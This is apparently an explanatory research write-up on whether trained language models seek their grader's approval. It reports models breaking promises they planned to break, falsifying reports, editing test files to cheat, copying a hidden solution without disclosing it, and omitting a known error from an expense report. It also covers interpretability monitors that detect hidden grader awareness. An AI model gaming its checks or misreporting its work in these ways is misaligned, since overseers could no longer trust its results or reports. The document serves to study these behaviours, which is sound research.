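The late checkpoint already broke promises at a high rate before it saw the documents. The rate stayed similar when the documents said that the grader wanted the task finished, and fell when they said that the grader wanted honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the discussion of promises made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking, whatever the documents said the grader wanted.

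A developer whose grader reliably rewarded honesty would therefore get a mostly honest model from the late checkpoint, at least on this task. But the model would stay honest only as long as it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a similar test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

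In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated every broken commitment as a failure. It considered stopping and admitting that it couldn't do the task, but predicted that the tests would then fail. It made the promise while planning to break it, and called this deception in its reasoning. But in a transcript from the style experiments, the model recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks and didn't mention that the leadership preferred double ones. If the model recalls documents about graders more easily when programming, some of the gap could reflect memory rather than loyalty.

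### Models trained to hack

Redwood Research had separately trained two models on programming tasks with tests they could cheat, and both had learned to edit the test files. Because Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training, the models provided an independent check. If learning to cheat makes a model pursue graders' approval more in general, these two models should have larger gaps than the models they were trained from.

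| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour before training to hack | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The figures are for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, averaged over the three authorities that opposed the grader. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models' use of that trick can't explain why they adopted the grader's style. The larger gaps suggest they had learned something broader than the trick.

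Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 changed much less, and its gap didn't reliably grow on the promise-breaking tasks. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to another company's model. Before they had any measurements to compare, Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. The measurements matched that impression, which mildly supports the method. But because the same kind of training affected the two models quite differently, the 86-point figure is weak evidence of what another model would do.

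### How far to trust the measurement

The main result comes from one training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Højmark and colleagues are more concerned about long assignments such as automated AI research, where the documents may be even harder for a model to recall. They also had to adjust the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If someone applied the method to a new model and found no gap, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the recipe didn't suit that model.

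Each percentage also comes from one trained copy, so chance may have affected it. To estimate how much results vary between training runs, the researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of documents, using an earlier recipe. The final rates ranged only from 82 to 86 per cent. However, any two samples shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so the true variation is probably greater.

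The method compares only the authorities the researchers choose. A model might care more about something they left out, such as OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave. Training on invented documents could also change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs about graders, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after training. A future model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs and hide its reaction.

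The results also don't rule out most of Turner's four explanations. They are evidence against the loose-language explanation, because a model that uses "reward" only to mean "doing the job well" shouldn't abandon its users' stated preference when the grader's preference changes. But a model that imitates stories about reward-seeking AIs would also follow the grader, as would one that pursues approval as a means to something else. The researchers deliberately included the second kind of model in their definition.

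### Signs of grader awareness inside the models

Researchers can also look for thoughts about graders in a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through the network while it works. Anthropic does this for its *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, relies mainly on a *natural language autoencoder*. This tool turns the activations at a given word into a short English description. Anthropic's researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript from programming environments, ran the tool on them, and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions referred to a grader. They used simpler detectors, called linear probes, to corroborate the findings.

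They distinguish *nominal* awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Most of the awareness they found was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's written reasoning. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the card, the model had hidden awareness in about 24 per cent of training episodes in the programming environments most open to exploitation, and it was exploitative in 6 per cent.

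In one example, a coding task's stored history included the finished solution, and nothing forbade the model from looking at it. The model copied a choice from the solution, justified it in writing as ordinary engineering, and didn't mention the solution in its final report. At that point, the tool produced a description of reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'".

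Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about a grader or acting on the thought. A better test is to interfere with the activations and see whether behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

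The effects of grader awareness may have been fairly minor. In the riskier environments, Anthropic found that it mainly influenced superficial habits of communication, and saw no reason to think that this significantly harmed the model's alignment. Grader awareness grew during training but was lower in deployment settings, as one would expect if it developed in response to grading. Anthropic has an interest in reaching reassuring conclusions about its own product, though it also published the unflattering examples. It ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways.

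Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, describes similar signs. In one case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and point out the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without any note. The tool described thoughts that the grader might be lenient and probably wouldn't care, although nobody had mentioned a grader. Such thoughts were the most prominent theme in the transcripts the researchers examined. We can't infer how common they are, because the researchers had selected transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model.

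The same card also contains contrary evidence. In a separate check of 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, reviewers found 16 in which the model saw a way to get more points but decided against it, reasoning that this would game the test or miss the point of the task. A model that cared only about its score would have taken the points, but one that cared about the approval of whoever might read the transcript could have turned them down. Anthropic also doesn't say how many other models or attempts took a similar opportunity.

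### Turner's criteria for a reward optimizer

These results concern approval, style and honesty, so they don't directly show whether training produces what Turner calls a reward optimizer. The table compares them with the criteria Turner published for proving him wrong, all of which a single system would have to meet.

| What Turner requires | The closest result | Does it qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
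| The system chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks | Two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts from targeted tests | No |
| The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction or demonstrations to maximize reward | The o3 run | Probably |
| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself | Redwood's models edited the test files that determined their reward | Arguably |

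To finish the programming task, which also earned reward, the model broke its promise. The 87 per cent rate of broken promises therefore measures how often it put the task and reward ahead of honesty, and can't be compared with the 70 per cent mark, which concerns Turner's choice between the task and reward. The style experiments don't test that choice either, because the program works whichever quotation marks it contains.

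The request for an odd number comes closer, because a model that gives an even number to satisfy the grader has chosen reward over the task it was given. The figure of 39 to 42 per cent combines results from this test and other targeted tests, which cover other kinds of conflict. Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompts for these tests, so some models may have recognized that they were being tested and behaved better than they otherwise would have.

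The o3 run fits the training requirement well because it was a real production run and the invented documents came afterwards. Those documents changed the model's beliefs about its grader but didn't tell it to obey. It is less certain that Redwood's models fit, because they were trained on tasks where editing the tests was an effective way to get a reward.

On influence over the signal, the o3 checkpoints often searched for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of samples on some tests, but reading the script doesn't change the reward. Redwood's models did change it, by editing test files. Because the tests help produce the reward, this could be considered tampering with the reward process. Turner might reply that the models had found another unintended way to pass the task, much like hardcoding the answers, and his criteria don't settle which description is right.

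In Mallen's honest test, researchers truthfully offer a model control over its reward. The test could settle whether trained models pursue the grader's approval if researchers gave it to a model trained in the ordinary way and made the model choose between its reward and its task, across many kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues didn't do this in their main experiments. Neither did Khursheed and colleagues, who more recently measured how readily models learn to cheat but didn't vary what the models believed about the grader.

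To refute the stricter of Turner's two predictions, researchers would also need evidence that the behaviour didn't come from text about AI in the model's pretraining data. The grader gap grew during the o3 run, which is a step towards such evidence because the early and late checkpoints had the same pretraining. But comparing checkpoints can't rule out that reinforcement learning strengthened an idea about how AIs behave that the model had already learned from that text.
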